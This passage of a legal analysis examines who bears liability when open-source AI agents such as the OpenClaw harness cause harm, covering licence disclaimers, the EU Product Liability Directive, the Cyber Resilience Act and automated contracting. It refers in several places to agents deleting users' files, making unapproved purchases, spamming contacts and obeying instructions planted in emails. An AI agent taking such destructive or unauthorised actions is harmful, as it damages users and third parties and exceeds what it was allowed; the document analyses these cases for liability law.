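Where EU product liability applies, the disclaimer has no effect on the victim's claim. Article 15 of the Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), requires member states to ensure that no contractual provision limits or excludes liability to the injured person. The reason, given in Recital 56, is that such provisions would undermine the protection of natural persons. The ban also covers national law, so a country could not use its rules on gifts to shield a developer from a claim under the directive. The directive it replaces contained a similar ban, but lawyers disputed whether software was a product.

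Developers cannot avoid the ban by adding a warning. Under Recital 31, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, because the test is the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect. A developer who displayed "this agent may delete your files" on the first screen would still have to defend the design, although a court also considers how the product is presented.

The ban applies only where the directive does, and the directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Steinberger described OpenClaw in March 2026 as "open source and non-commercial", according to BeInCrypto, but a court will look at the facts rather than his description. If the software is exempt, Article 15 does not apply and only national law limits the disclaimer. The directive also leaves contract and ordinary negligence claims under national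 law in place, so the disclaimer may defeat one of a victim's claims but not another.

Businesses may still use contracts to divide the cost among themselves. Under Article 12, a manufacturer that builds software into its product can agree not to seek reimbursement from the software's maker, if the maker was a micro or small enterprise when it placed the software on the market. The victim can still sue the manufacturer. It is unclear whether the general wording of an MIT licence counts as such an agreement, so a small company that sells an agent component should ask its customers for an express waiver.

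### People who never received the licence

The MIT disclaimer covers "any claim", not just claims by users, but a developer cannot take away an outsider's rights with a license. Apache 2.0 and GPLv3 are more precise because they exclude liability only "to you", meaning the person who receives the software. Boyd's wife, who received some of the 500 messages, was an outsider, as are clients whose files a freelancer keeps on a disk. Outsiders must still show that the developer owed them a duty of care.

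The disclaimer can still apply when an outsider successfully sues the user and the user then asks the developer for reimbursement, because the user did receive the licence. GPLv3 expressly excludes liability for "losses sustained by you or third parties", and the broad wording of the MIT licence probably has the same effect. The user could then bear the whole loss even if the fault lay mainly in the harness.

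### Should courts honour it?

The best argument for the disclaimer is that developers who give their software away can't pass the cost of liability on to users. Suppose half a million installations are running and each year one in 10,000 causes a loss of €10,500, as in the deletion case. The losses total €525,000 a year, or €1.05 per installation. A company could add that amount to its price and buy insurance. A developer who charges nothing has no price to add it to, and a volunteer's bill would grow with every new user while their income did not.

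Users can also get a warranty from someone other than the developer. Section 9 of Apache 2.0 allows anyone who redistributes the software to sell a warranty with it, provided the seller acts only on its own behalf and protects the other contributors from any resulting claims. An integrator can therefore sell a version with a warranty even if the developer gives the code away without one.

The disclaimer works poorly as a bargain because ordinary users have little reason to open a licence file, and those who do learn nothing about the risks of the particular software. The same 171 words accompany a charting library and an agent that can empty a bank account. Wording can be more specific. Wind River's *Health-Related Additional Disclaimer of Warranty and Limitation of Liability*, an addition to Apache 2.0, states that using the code is no substitute for a health care provider's standard practice.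 GPLv3 suggests that interactive programs show a short notice about the missing warranty when they start. An agent's developer could combine the two approaches by having the agent tell the user, before the first task, that it can delete files and spend money without asking.

The argument about money justifies the "as is" sentence better than the liability sentence. Nobody who accepts a free tool can fairly demand that it be good, and the user with the board documents had little reason to complain about its quality. It is less obvious that giving software away should excuse carelessness that destroys what the recipient already owned. Drawing the line at gross negligence is a reasonable compromise, since a volunteer can avoid gross negligence without insurance or a testing department. Its weakness is that a freelancer who loses €10,500 through an ordinary programming mistake gets nothing from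 the developer.

### The three cases

In the purchase case, the disclaimer is a strong defence against the user's claim for €3,780. A free download probably carries no implied warranty in the United States, and a user who accepted the licence must show gross negligence to overcome the liability sentence. In Germany the liability sentence is probably void, but gift law gives the developers much the same protection. The user would have a stronger claim with evidence that the developers knew the harness dropped spending limits and did nothing about it.

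The freelancer in the deletion case faces the same obstacles under national law. If the developer supplied the agent commercially and the Product Liability Directive applies, the disclaimer cannot block a claim under the directive, although the directive does not cover every kind of lost file. If the freelancer bought the agent from an integrator, the integrator's terms and the rules on paid products matter more than the MIT licence.

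In the stranger case, the small company never accepted a licence, so no contract bars its €6,000 claim against the developer, though it still needs a legal ground. If it sues the user instead and wins, the disclaimer will probably prevent the user from recovering the €6,000 from the developer.

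## Whether EU law reaches the developer

A licence's warranty disclaimer cannot block a claim under the EU's Product Liability Directive, so an open-source developer's main protection is that the directive may not apply to them. Whether it applies depends less on the licence than on how the developer supplies the agent and what they receive in return, since a company can sell software under the same MIT licence that a volunteer uses to give it away.

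A court can work through the directive in this order:

1. Was the thing that caused the harm software, or only information?
2. If it was free and open-source software, did its developer supply it in the course of a commercial activity?
3. If not, did somebody else build it into a commercial product, or change it and supply the result commercially?
4. Did the person who supplied it commercially first place it on the EU market after 9 December 2026?

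### Software and "mere source code"

The European Union's directive defines a product as any movable item, including software. Under recital 13, this applies whether the software runs on the user's device or on a supplier's server, so a harness and a hosted model can both be products. The same recital excludes information, such as media files, e-books and "the mere source code of software".

A developer might therefore argue that a public code repository contains only information. A footnote in the European Commission's draft guidance on another law, *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), supports this argument. It treats computer code itself as outside the directive, even when a manufacturer places it on the market, though national tort law may still apply. Read literally, the footnote is too broad, because all software consists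 of code and the directive expressly covers software. Programs in many languages also run directly from source code, so the file a programmer reads may be the same file that deletes a freelancer's photos.

Recital 13 also states that software can cause damage "through its execution". This suggests a more workable distinction, under which a package with an install command is software and code published for study is information. The Court of Justice of the EU has not yet ruled on this.

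The exclusion is also weaker than it looks because it appears only in a recital, one of the numbered explanations that precede a law's articles. *EU CRA*, a commentary on the Cyber Resilience Act, quotes a 1998 judgment holding that a preamble "has no binding legal force" and cannot justify departing from the articles. Recitals are still relevant, according to the commentary, because judges read them. Non-commercial developers have firmer protection because their exclusion is in an article.

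### What makes free software commercial

Article 2(2) excludes free and open-source software that is "developed or supplied outside the course of ...". The directive does not define commercial activity, but its other definitions show that charging nothing is not enough to qualify for the exclusion. A manufacturer can make a product available on the market "whether in return for payment or free of charge", and recital 26 gives the example of products supplied in a sponsoring campaign.

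Under Recital 14, contributing to free software or uploading it to an open repository does not count as making it available on the market, unless this happens in the course of a commercial activity. When non-profit organisations supply such software, they are in principle acting outside a business context, with the same exception. The directive applies if the developer supplies the software in exchange for a price, or for personal data used for anything beyond improving its security, compatibility or interoperability.

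An agent's developer could unintentionally meet the data condition, because an agent handles its user's email, contacts and files. Collecting crash reports solely to fix security holes is allowed. If users must hand over their conversations so that the developer can train a model or sell advertising, the software is no longer exempt. Text that a harness sends to a hosted model is a separate matter, because the model provider receives it under its own contract with the user and the developer may receive nothing.

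The rules on proof favour the claimant. Article 10 requires the claimant to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but under Article 11(1)(a) a manufacturer that denies placing the product on the market must prove it to escape liability. A developer could reply that Article 2(2) limits the scope of the whole directive, so the claimant must first show that the directive applies. The text does not clearly settle this. Developers would be wise to keep their accounts, their sponsorship agreements and a record of what data each release collects.

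### The 2026 guidance and how far it carries over

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets cybersecurity requirements for digital products. Whether it applies also depends on whether a supplier acts "in the course of a commercial activity". On 27 July 2026 the Commission approved about 80 pages of guidance on the CRA. Formal adoption must wait until every language version is ready, according to *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, an independent guide from cyberresilienceact.eu.

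Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) sets out the guidance's main answers on free software:

- **Price:** anyone who charges for the software itself places it on the market. A free "community" version remains outside, even if its code is almost identical to a paid version.
- **Other income:** free software counts as commercial if its publisher uses it to monetise other products or services.
- **Support:** the option to buy training, consultancy or technical support separately does not make the software commercial.
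- **Donations:** a donation link does not show an intention to make a profit, even if donations exceed costs. Donations that work as a price for access do.

The answer on donations is generous, given that recital 15 of the CRA lists donations that exceed costs as a sign of commercial activity. The European Commission's March 2026 draft gives examples of donations that amount to a price, such as when a publisher provides security updates only to donors. OpenSSF's *Stewards Playbook* says that charging for pre-compiled, ready-to-run binaries can also place free software on the market.

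Under the draft, if a manufacturer pays an individual developer to add a feature and the developer publishes it for everyone, the developer has not placed the software on the market. In a project with many programmers, the responsible party is whoever publishes the software and has primary control over its development and releases. Other contributors are not responsible, even if they have technical permission to change the code.

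This guidance does not bind a court even on the CRA, and the draft is by its own terms "not applicable to other EU laws". It is still persuasive in a product liability case because the EU adopted both laws on the same day and based many of their definitions on the same body of product rules. But its answers do not automatically apply there, because the two laws differ on at least three points that matter for agents.

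The CRA and the Product Liability Directive differ first in how they treat non-profits. The CRA's recital 18 protects a non-profit that spends all its earnings, after costs, on non-profit objectives. The draft applies this to a free browser that earns money from search engine partnerships and concludes that the browser is not on the market. The Product Liability Directive's recital 14 has no such rule, and it covers software supplied for a price, with no exception for charities.

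The CRA and the directive also treat small earnings differently. Under the draft, an individual may bundle paid support with free software and remain outside the CRA if the price covers only actual costs, including reasonable living expenses. The directive has no equivalent allowance, so a volunteer who charges €5 a month for access to an agent might have no obligations under the CRA and still be strictly liable for the harm it causes.

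The laws also treat hosting differently. According to Lewis Silkin, the final guidance does not treat software that only runs remotely as a product under the CRA. The Product Liability Directive covers software supplied as an online service, so a company that runs agents on its own servers may still fall under the directive even if the CRA does not apply.

### Stewards

The CRA creates a middle category that the Product Liability Directive lacks, the open-source software steward. A steward is an organisation, other than a manufacturer, that gives sustained support to free software intended for commercial activities and ensures its viability. Individuals cannot be stewards. The European Commission's page on open source lists stewards' main duties under Article 24, which are to adopt a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the supervisory authorities and report exploited vulnerabilities and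 severe incidents. Stewards do not face administrative fines for breaches.

OpenClaw's foundation appears to fit this description. It employs engineers and signs the releases, and Nvidia and Microsoft build the software into their own offerings. Under the draft guidance, a steward that supplies engineers has to report exploited vulnerabilities, while one that only manages a project's brand or collects donations does not.

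These duties have probably not begun yet. Fermigier (2026), in *Cyber Resilience Act*, explains that manufacturers have had to report since 11 September 2026. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours, followed by a final report. The rest of the regulation, including Article 24, does not apply until 11 December 2027.

Fermigier also points out a conflict between language versions. The English text defines a steward as a legal person "other than a manufacturer", which suggests that a company that manufactures one product can't be a steward for another. The French text refers to "the manufacturer", which only prevents a company from holding both roles for the same product. The guidance is more permissive than either, because it lets a company be the manufacturer of its paid edition and the steward of the free edition. All 24 language versions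 have equal force, so the Court of Justice may eventually have to resolve the conflict.

A victim can't claim compensation from a foundation merely because it is a steward. Under the Product Liability Directive, a developer is either a manufacturer with strict liability or not covered. A foundation could cite its steward status as evidence that it doesn't supply software commercially, though a court need not accept this.

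If a developer falls under the directive, the CRA can help the claimant. The Commission's *FAQs on the CRA* describe the two laws as complementary and confirm that cybersecurity requirements are relevant to whether a product is defective. Under Article 10(2) of the directive, a court must presume a defect if the product breached a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent that kind of damage, unless the defendant proves otherwise.

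### The AI Act's exemptions

Article 2(12) of the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, except high-risk systems, systems used for the practices banned in Article 5, and systems subject to the transparency duties in Article 50. These exceptions depend on what the system does, whether or not anyone earns money from it. A hobbyist's agent that chats with strangers may therefore fall under Article 50, which requires providers to ensure that people know they are dealing with AI. The 2026 amendments mainly gave providers of high-risk systems more time to comply.

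Article 53 separately spares providers of open models some documentation duties if they publish the weights and the model does not pose a systemic risk. Recital 103 withholds the special treatment from AI components that their developers monetise, including through technical support. A developer who sells optional support could therefore be non-commercial under the CRA guidance and still lose the AI Act's more favourable treatment.

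The AI Act does not give victims a right to compensation, and the Commission has withdrawn the AI Liability Directive it had proposed to make such claims easier. Complying with the AI Act, or being exempt from it, does not settle whether an open-source developer is liable under the Product Liability Directive, which has its own test.

### Companies that build on a free agent

Under Recital 15 of the European Union's directive, a manufacturer that builds free, non-commercial software into a commercial product can be liable for defects in that software. The software's author cannot, because the author never placed it on the market. If a freelancer buys a packaged agent that wipes a disk because of a fault in the open-source harness, the seller can be liable even though OpenClaw's programmers wrote the faulty code.

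The integrator is also responsible for other components it supplies or allows others to supply as part of the product. Under Recital 18, however, a manufacturer does not consent to a component merely by making it technically possible to add one or by recommending certain brands. An integrator that leaves the ClawHub directory accessible is therefore probably not responsible for every skill on it, but it probably is responsible for a skill that it preinstalls or advertises as a feature. An integrator that packages an agent with a particular model would also have difficulty arguing that the model is somebody else's product.

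An integrator that has compensated a victim may want to recover the money from the software's author. Article 14 allows recourse only against others who are liable under the directive, and a non-commercial author is not. National law might allow a separate claim, but the integrator accepted the open-source licence, so the author could invoke its disclaimer of liability.

If the component's maker is commercial, the victim can claim the full amount from either company. A small maker with an Article 12 waiver can rely on it if the integrator seeks reimbursement. Under the EU's general definition, a small enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. The staff and finances of linked and partner companies count towards these limits, so a small subsidiary of a large group does not qualify.

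### Forks and private changes

A fork is a separately maintained version of a program that starts from a copy of its code. Under Article 8(2), anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially counts as its manufacturer. Product safety law may set the threshold for a substantial modification. If it doesn't, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and must also create, change or increase a danger.

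The draft CRA guidance includes an example of an application that resembles an agent. An application that organises and searches a person's emails and documents receives an update that lets it make automated decisions about what to show or suppress. Under the draft, this update is a substantial modification. By the same reasoning, forking a read-only email assistant so that it can delete messages or make payments would be a substantial modification.

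Article 11(1)(g) lets a modifier avoid liability by proving that the defect lies in a part its changes did not affect. This defence may not be available to a company that forks a non-commercial agent, because the directive defines a substantial modification as a change to a product already "placed on the market or put into service". If the original agent never was, the company would be the manufacturer of the whole program, including the code it copied. This reading matches the rule for integrators and avoids leaving nobody liable for the copied code, but the directive does not state it expressly.

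People who change an agent only for their private use, as Boyd did when he patched OpenClaw, do not supply it to anyone. The position of a business that does the same is less certain, because the definition of a manufacturer includes someone who develops a product for their own use, and a product can be "put into service" through its first use in a commercial activity. In the stranger case, a business that heavily modified its agent might therefore be a manufacturer as well as a user. That would not help the small company with the booking system, because only natural persons can claim compensation under the directive.

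A developer outside the EU is also covered if it places a product on the EU market. Article 8 adds the importer and any authorised representative in the EU as defendants. When users download software directly from an American project, there may be no importer or representative, and the victim may have to enforce a European judgment in the United States.

### Six developers

| Developer | Product Liability Directive | Cyber Resilience Act | Is the answer settled? |
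|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist who publishes a free agent and earns nothing from it | Outside | Outside | Yes |
| Project funded by voluntary donations | Probably outside | Outside for an individual; an organisation may be a steward | Mostly; unsettled if donors receive benefits |
| Sponsored foundation like OpenClaw's | Probably outside | Probably a steward | No |
| Company with a free core and paid hosting | Hosting covered; free core uncertain | Steward or manufacturer for the core | No, as regards the free core |
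| Company that bundles the agent into a paid product | Covered, including the free component | Manufacturer of its own product | Yes |
| Fork | Outside if non-commercial; covered if commercial | Same distinction | No, as regards a commercial fork's liability for code it did not change |

OpenClaw's foundation has good arguments for exemption. It has no paid edition, anyone can download the releases, and users can turn off the daily version check. A claimant would point to the salaried staff, the corporate donors and the lead developer's job at OpenAI, which sells models that agents use. Under recital 18 of the CRA, the way a project was financed doesn't count in the assessment, but the Product Liability Directive has no similar sentence.

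Article 2(2) excludes software "developed or supplied" outside a commercial activity. Read literally, the "or" means that non-commercial supply is enough, even if companies paid for some of the development. This reading also fits the purpose of the exclusion, since software reaches the market when someone supplies it, not when someone writes it. The foundation is therefore probably exempt at present. It could lose the exemption by selling an enterprise edition or reserving security updates for donors. If a model provider paid the foundation to make its model the default in OpenClaw, this would resemble the browser's search partnerships. The CRA guidance would allow that, but a court applying the Product Liability Directive might not.

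The company with a free core and paid hosting is harder to classify. Under the draft CRA guidance, the free community version is a separate product that the company has not placed on the market. But the draft also describes a free VPN application through which users can pay for additional servers, and it considers that application commercial because the publisher uses it to monetise other services. A free agent with a built-in button for buying hosting resembles the VPN application. An agent that works fully on the user's own machine, from a company that sells hosting separately on its website, is closer to the ordinary community version. The victim's case gets stronger the more the free agent serves to sell the paid service.

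### The start date for software that keeps changing

The new directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still governs those placed on the market before that date. Read literally, neither covers a product placed on the market on 9 December itself, although recital 63 suggests that the new one should. The 1985 directive also protected volunteers, because it exempted producers who acted neither for an economic purpose nor in the course of a business.

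Each unit of a physical product has its own date of placement on the market, but the draft CRA guidance treats every copy of a downloaded software version as placed on the market when the developer first offers that version. If a company releases version 1.0.0 on 1 January, a copy bought on 15 January still counts as placed on the market on 1 January. A minor update, version 1.0.1, keeps the original date, and only a substantial modification creates a new one. Recital 40 of the Product Liability Directive similarly treats substantially modified software as newly supplied when the change occurs, including when an AI system's continuous learning causes the change.

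If courts follow this approach, a commercial agent first released in November 2026 could remain under the old directive through dozens of bug fixes, even for someone who downloads it in 2028. Under the final CRA guidance, as quoted by Lewis Silkin, a security update is not substantial if it leaves the product's purpose unchanged and adds no new cybersecurity risks, even if the technical changes are significant. An update that first allowed the agent to spend money would bring it under the new directive if the developer's original risk assessment had not covered payments. In the purchase case, the claimant would need to know which release introduced payments as well as which release was running. A court might instead reject the analogy with the CRA and treat each release as a separate product, which would bring far more software under the new directive.

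A non-commercial project has no such date because it has never placed its software on the market. If OpenClaw's foundation began selling an enterprise edition in 2027, that edition would fall under the new directive, even if much of its code dated from 2025.

Once a commercial product is covered, its manufacturer can remain responsible after release. Under Article 11(2), the manufacturer cannot avoid liability by showing that a defect arose later if the defect came from an update, or the lack of a necessary safety update, within its control. Recital 51 makes an exception when the owner does not install an update they were offered. The manufacturer of a commercial agent with a flaw like ClawJacked could therefore be liable for an attack before the fix was released, but might avoid liability to a user who ignored the fix for months.

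### National law

Each member state must transpose the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. If a country misses the deadline, a victim there generally can't sue a private developer on the basis of the directive alone. But national courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the state may owe compensation for losses caused by its delay. A claimant should therefore check whether the national law is in force before relying on the directive.

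The national laws should be similar, because Article 3 prohibits states from offering more or less protection than the directive does, unless the directive allows it. One exception that could matter for agents is the defence that the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. Manufacturers who prove this normally escape liability, but Article 18 lets states keep existing rules that remove the defence, or remove it for specific categories of products if the public interest justifies doing so.

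An agent's maker might argue under the defence that nobody could have predicted a particular mistake by the model. Recital 32 weakens that argument, because it provides that a manufacturer who designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Only in countries that have kept the defence could it still succeed, for a fault in the harness that no available test would have found.

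## Which losses EU product liability compensates

The Product Liability Directive applies to a company that sells a packaged agent, but if the agent is defective, the directive requires the company to compensate only certain people for certain kinds of harm. Most of the losses agents have caused people so far fall outside these limits.

### The people and losses covered

Article 5 of the Product Liability Directive gives a claim to natural persons, meaning human beings and not companies. An insurer that has paid such a person can take over the claim. Article 6 limits the claim to these types of damage:

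- death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health;
- damage to property, except property used exclusively for professional purposes and the defective product itself;
- destruction or corruption of data that are not used for professional purposes.

If a victim has suffered one of these kinds of harm, the manufacturer must compensate them for all the financial loss that results. National law determines how compensation is calculated and whether it also covers non-financial harm, such as pain. The 1985 directive made victims bear the first €500 of property damage and let member states cap a manufacturer's total liability. The new directive drops both limits (Wagner, 2024, *Next Generation EU Product Liability*).

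Pure economic loss, which is lost money that does not follow from injury, damaged property or destroyed data, does not trigger liability under recital 24. The same sum would be recoverable if it were wages lost because of an injury. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) gives the example of flawed investment software that shrinks a customer's assets. A user's loss when an agent buys an overpriced flight is hard to distinguish from that customer's loss, though the user might argue that money is property too.

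The directive covers property used partly for work, but not data used partly for work. If a freelancer uses a laptop for both clients and family, damage to it is covered, and according to the European Law Institute the manufacturer has to prove that the use was exclusively professional. A contact list that mixes friends and clients is unprotected, because any professional use of data rules out compensation. The European Commission's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* (2022), its original proposal, would have excluded only data used exclusively for work, so it would have protected the contact list but not a freelancer's client files.

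The new directive's exclusion of professional data should still apply if a freelancer argues that wiping a disk damages the disk, which is mixed-use property, and that the lost client files are a consequence of that damage. Otherwise, the exclusion would cover almost nothing. Wagner notes that the legal status of lost data was heavily contested in Germany before the reform.

The EU product liability directive covers harm to data only when the data are destroyed or corrupted. If a malicious skill copies a user's passwords and private letters, the user has no claim under the directive for the leak itself, though EU data protection law may provide one.

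### What private photos are worth

Under recital 20 of the directive, destroying data may cause no financial loss if the victim can retrieve them at no cost, for example from a backup or by downloading them again. Wagner expects compensation for private data to be rare, because an owner who has a copy loses nothing, and losing the only copy of holiday photos is a sentimental loss. He argues that the directive does not cover sentimental loss at all. This goes too far, since Article 6(2) includes non-financial loss where national law compensates it.

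The photos in the deletion case fall between Wagner's two situations, because the freelancer can get them back, but only by paying €1,500, which is a financial loss. *New EU Product Liability Directive Comes Into Force* (2024), a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, adds that victims can claim recovery costs only if they have incurred them. The freelancer would therefore be wise to pay for the recovery before suing and keep the invoice. If the photos had also been in a free cloud account, the claim would be worth nothing.

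Other private files can be worth far more. An agent might delete the only copy of the key to someone's cryptocurrency wallet. Because the directive covers all financial loss that follows from destroyed private data, the owner could arguably claim the value of the coins.

### What makes an agent defective

Under Article 7 of the directive, a product is defective if it falls short of the safety that the law requires or that people can rightly expect. Poor performance alone, such as writing clumsy emails, does not make an agent defective, but erasing family photos during a routine task may. The European Law Institute explains that the definition of defect and the list of damage depend on each other, since a definition that included lack of usefulness would allow claims for pure economic loss. The exception is a product whose whole purpose is to prevent damage, so a plug-in sold to block dangerous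 delete commands can be defective simply because it does not block them.

The test is what the public at large may expect, not what the particular victim expected. Courts also consider the needs of the intended users, so a commercial seller might argue that its agent is meant for skilled users, much as Steinberger has described OpenClaw as a tool for "tech savvy people". But the European Law Institute reads that factor as raising the standard for children, the elderly and other vulnerable groups. A company that advertises an agent to everyone could hardly use the factor to lower the standard.

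Courts must also consider reasonably foreseeable use, which under recital 31 includes misuse caused by a lapse of concentration. The recital refers to machinery, but a person who approves an agent's fortieth request without reading it behaves similarly. A seller should therefore expect some careless approvals and design the riskiest actions accordingly. A seller cannot make up for an unsafe design with a warning. Advertising can also raise expectations of safety, so if a seller promises that its agent always asks before deleting, an agent that does not ask is easier to call defective.

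Another factor that applies particularly well to agents is a product's ability to learn or acquire new features after release. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as accumulating memory and adjusting their plans in response to results. Recital 32 keeps the manufacturer liable for unexpected behaviour, and the European Law Institute infers that the ability to learn could itself be the defect. Showing that an agent was harmless when sold and became dangerous after a month of use would not help its seller much.

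The other factor is the foreseeable effect of other products on the agent. A harness is designed to work with other people's models, plug-ins and websites. The European Law Institute understands this factor to include protection against harmful influence from other software and corrupt data. On that reading, an agent that follows instructions planted in an email could be defective even if its own code runs as the programmers intended.

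A harmful action does not always prove a defect, however. The European Law Institute cautions that software errors are constant and largely unavoidable, and that nobody is entitled to absolute safety. Lawyers also disagree about whether a court may compare the cost of a safer design with its benefits, and the Court of Justice of the EU has not yet decided the question. The answer hardly matters in the deletion case, because the public does not expect an assistant to wipe a disk and a confirmation step would have cost little. It matters more for subtle mistakes that only expensive testing would have caught, where a cost comparison would favour the seller.

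Under Article 7(3), a product is not defective solely because a better version exists. A claimant in a case like ClawJacked would therefore have to show what was unsafe about the old version, because the fix alone would not prove a defect.

### Disclosure and presumptions

The directive eases the claimant's burden of proof. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can have the court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The order can cover documents that the defendant has to compile specially, and the court can require the defendant to present evidence in an understandable form. Latham & Watkins ask how anyone could present source code in such a form.

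The seller can also ask the court to order a user who sues to hand over the session log. This is important when the agent runs on the user's own computer, because the seller may have no record of what happened. The directive does not regulate disclosure by third parties, so if a freelancer sues only the company that packaged the agent, national procedural law determines whether the model provider has to produce its records.

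A court must presume a defect if a mandatory safety rule was breached, the defendant fails to make a required disclosure, or an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. Recital 46 gives an exploding glass bottle as an example of such a malfunction. Under the same recital, the absence of a legally required logging function counts as a breach of a safety rule. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect.

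Under Article 10(4), if a claimant still faces excessive difficulties despite disclosure, especially because of technical complexity, the court presumes a defect or a causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely. The claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works. This should help a freelancer whose agent destroyed its own log along with the disk. The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions.

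An agent that wipes a disk when told to sort some invoices closely resembles the exploding bottle. The comparison is weaker if the user wrote "free up as much space as you can", because the presumption, as the European Law Institute notes, requires some understanding of what the product should never do. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) expects defects in complex, adaptive systems to be difficult to interpret, while Latham & Watkins fear that manufacturers will have to prove their AI free of defects. Much will depend on how readily judges accept that a claimant's difficulties are excessive.

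National law still defines the causal link, which could matter when the user approved the harmful action. The European Law Institute notes that the directive does not settle cases where software prompts a person to make the harmful decision. A seller that builds in an approval step makes its agent safer and can also argue that the user's decision caused the harm.

### Defences and the victim's carelessness

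Manufacturers cannot use the defence that a defect arose after release if the defect comes from software or updates within their control. Wagner describes the principle as liability that follows control over the risk. The defence is therefore most likely to succeed when a user has installed a plug-in that the seller neither supplied nor approved.

Under recital 52 of the directive, the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect does not depend on what the company itself knew. Many published accounts describe agents that lost instructions or obeyed planted ones, so a seller in 2026 could not plausibly call those risks undiscoverable. A company that supplies only the harness also has a defence if the integrator's design caused the defect, for example because the integrator switched off the approval step.

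The manufacturer owes the victim the same amount even if an attacker was involved, but a court can reduce it if the victim was also at fault, for example by failing to install an update that would have prevented the damage (recital 55). The directive sets no percentages for this reduction. If a court held the freelancer 40% responsible for giving the agent access to the whole disk without keeping a backup, the €1,500 would fall to €900.

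### The three cases

| Loss | Amount | Recoverable under the directive | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase case: excess fare | €3,780 | €0 | Pure economic loss |
| Deletion case: client files | €9,000 | €0 | Professional data |
| Deletion case: private photos | €1,500 | €1,500 | Cost of restoring private data |
| Stranger case: disrupted bookings | €6,000 | €0 | The victim is a company |
| **Total** | **€20,280** | **€1,500** | **About 7%** |

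The freelancer could recover at most €1,500, and would receive the full amount only if the supplier acted commercially, the new directive applies to the release, the agent was defective and the freelancer was not at fault. A freelancer who had downloaded OpenClaw from its foundation would probably recover nothing. Being a sole trader, and therefore a natural person, would not help the small company, because lost bookings would still be a pure economic loss.

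The result would change if the harm were different. If an agent that manages a smart home turned off the heating in January and a burst pipe caused €12,000 of damage to a private house, the owner could claim the full amount. A patient injured because an agent reordered the wrong dose of a medicine could claim medical costs and lost earnings, including income from professional work. The user in the purchase case could claim for distress over the ticket only if it led to a medically recognised condition.

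Some results are hard to defend. If an agent ruined the freelancer's €2,000 laptop by installing faulty firmware, the manufacturer would owe €2,000 because the freelancer also uses the laptop privately. But the manufacturer would owe nothing for €9,000 of client files if the agent erased them and left the laptop intact.

### Damage limits and the open-source exemption

For losses like these, Article 6's limits on which damage is compensated have a greater effect than the exemption for non-commercial software, which debate about open-source agents tends to focus on. If the EU abolished the exemption and kept Article 6, the victims in the three cases could recover at most €1,500. If it kept the exemption but compensated every kind of loss to every victim, a commercial integrator could owe €20,280.

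Among the reported incidents, Article 6 also does not cover Boyd's unwanted messages, the lost place on a gym waitlist or Replit's deleted company data, and Yue put no price on her emails. The 7% figure comes from three invented cases, so it is not an estimate of real claims. The exemption will matter more if people routinely let free agents control heating, vehicles or medical equipment.

Supporters of the present rules can point to Article 2(4), which leaves national contract and fault law in place, so a victim without a claim under the directive may still have another. The user in the purchase case might sue an integrator for breach of contract, and the small company might sue someone for negligence. But these claims do not come with the directive's presumptions or its ban on disclaimers. Wagner sees no good reason to treat business property worse than private property and regrets the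 resulting two-track system. A large firm can insure itself or negotiate better terms, but the small company in the stranger case had nobody to negotiate with.

People who lose money may also lack other protection. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan Chase warned in October 2026 that customers who give an agent their login details will bear the losses themselves.

The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would not have closed this gap on its own. Wagner notes that it would have made evidence easier to obtain and fault easier to prove under national law, without creating any new claims. According to Linklaters' *Tackling AI liability*, a study for the European Parliament recommended that the directive also cover pure economic loss and harm to professional users. Another study for Parliament, Bertolini's *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), recommends strict liability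 for a single responsible operator, but only for high-risk systems. An agent that books flights would not normally fall into that category.

*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules, while the centre-right replied that the AI Act was enough. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house. EU product liability already covers the damage to the house, but it would not cover the extra expense if the charger merely ran up the electricity bill, which is closer to the loss in the purchase case.

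## What the user owes for the agent's purchases

The user in the purchase case has lost €3,780 only if he has to pay for the €4,200 ticket. If he can cancel the ticket, undo the contract or get a refund from his bank, he may have little left to claim from a developer. His dealings with the airline and the bank therefore come first, and the law is mostly against him in both.

### Whose contract it is

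Courts generally treat a program as a tool, so when an AI agent places an order, the person using it has placed the order. In law, an agent is a person with authority to act for somebody else, and an AI agent does not qualify because software cannot hold authority or owe duties.

Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute. Under section 14, two programs can form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed what they did. The airline's booking system and the user's agent can therefore conclude a sale while the user is asleep. According to the drafters' comments, the intention a contract requires comes from the programming and use of the machine. The drafters were thinking mainly of simple ordering software, but they expected programs to become more autonomous and left courts room to adapt.

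In 2024, the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has no force until a country enacts it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes a system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. But the other party to the contract cannot rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

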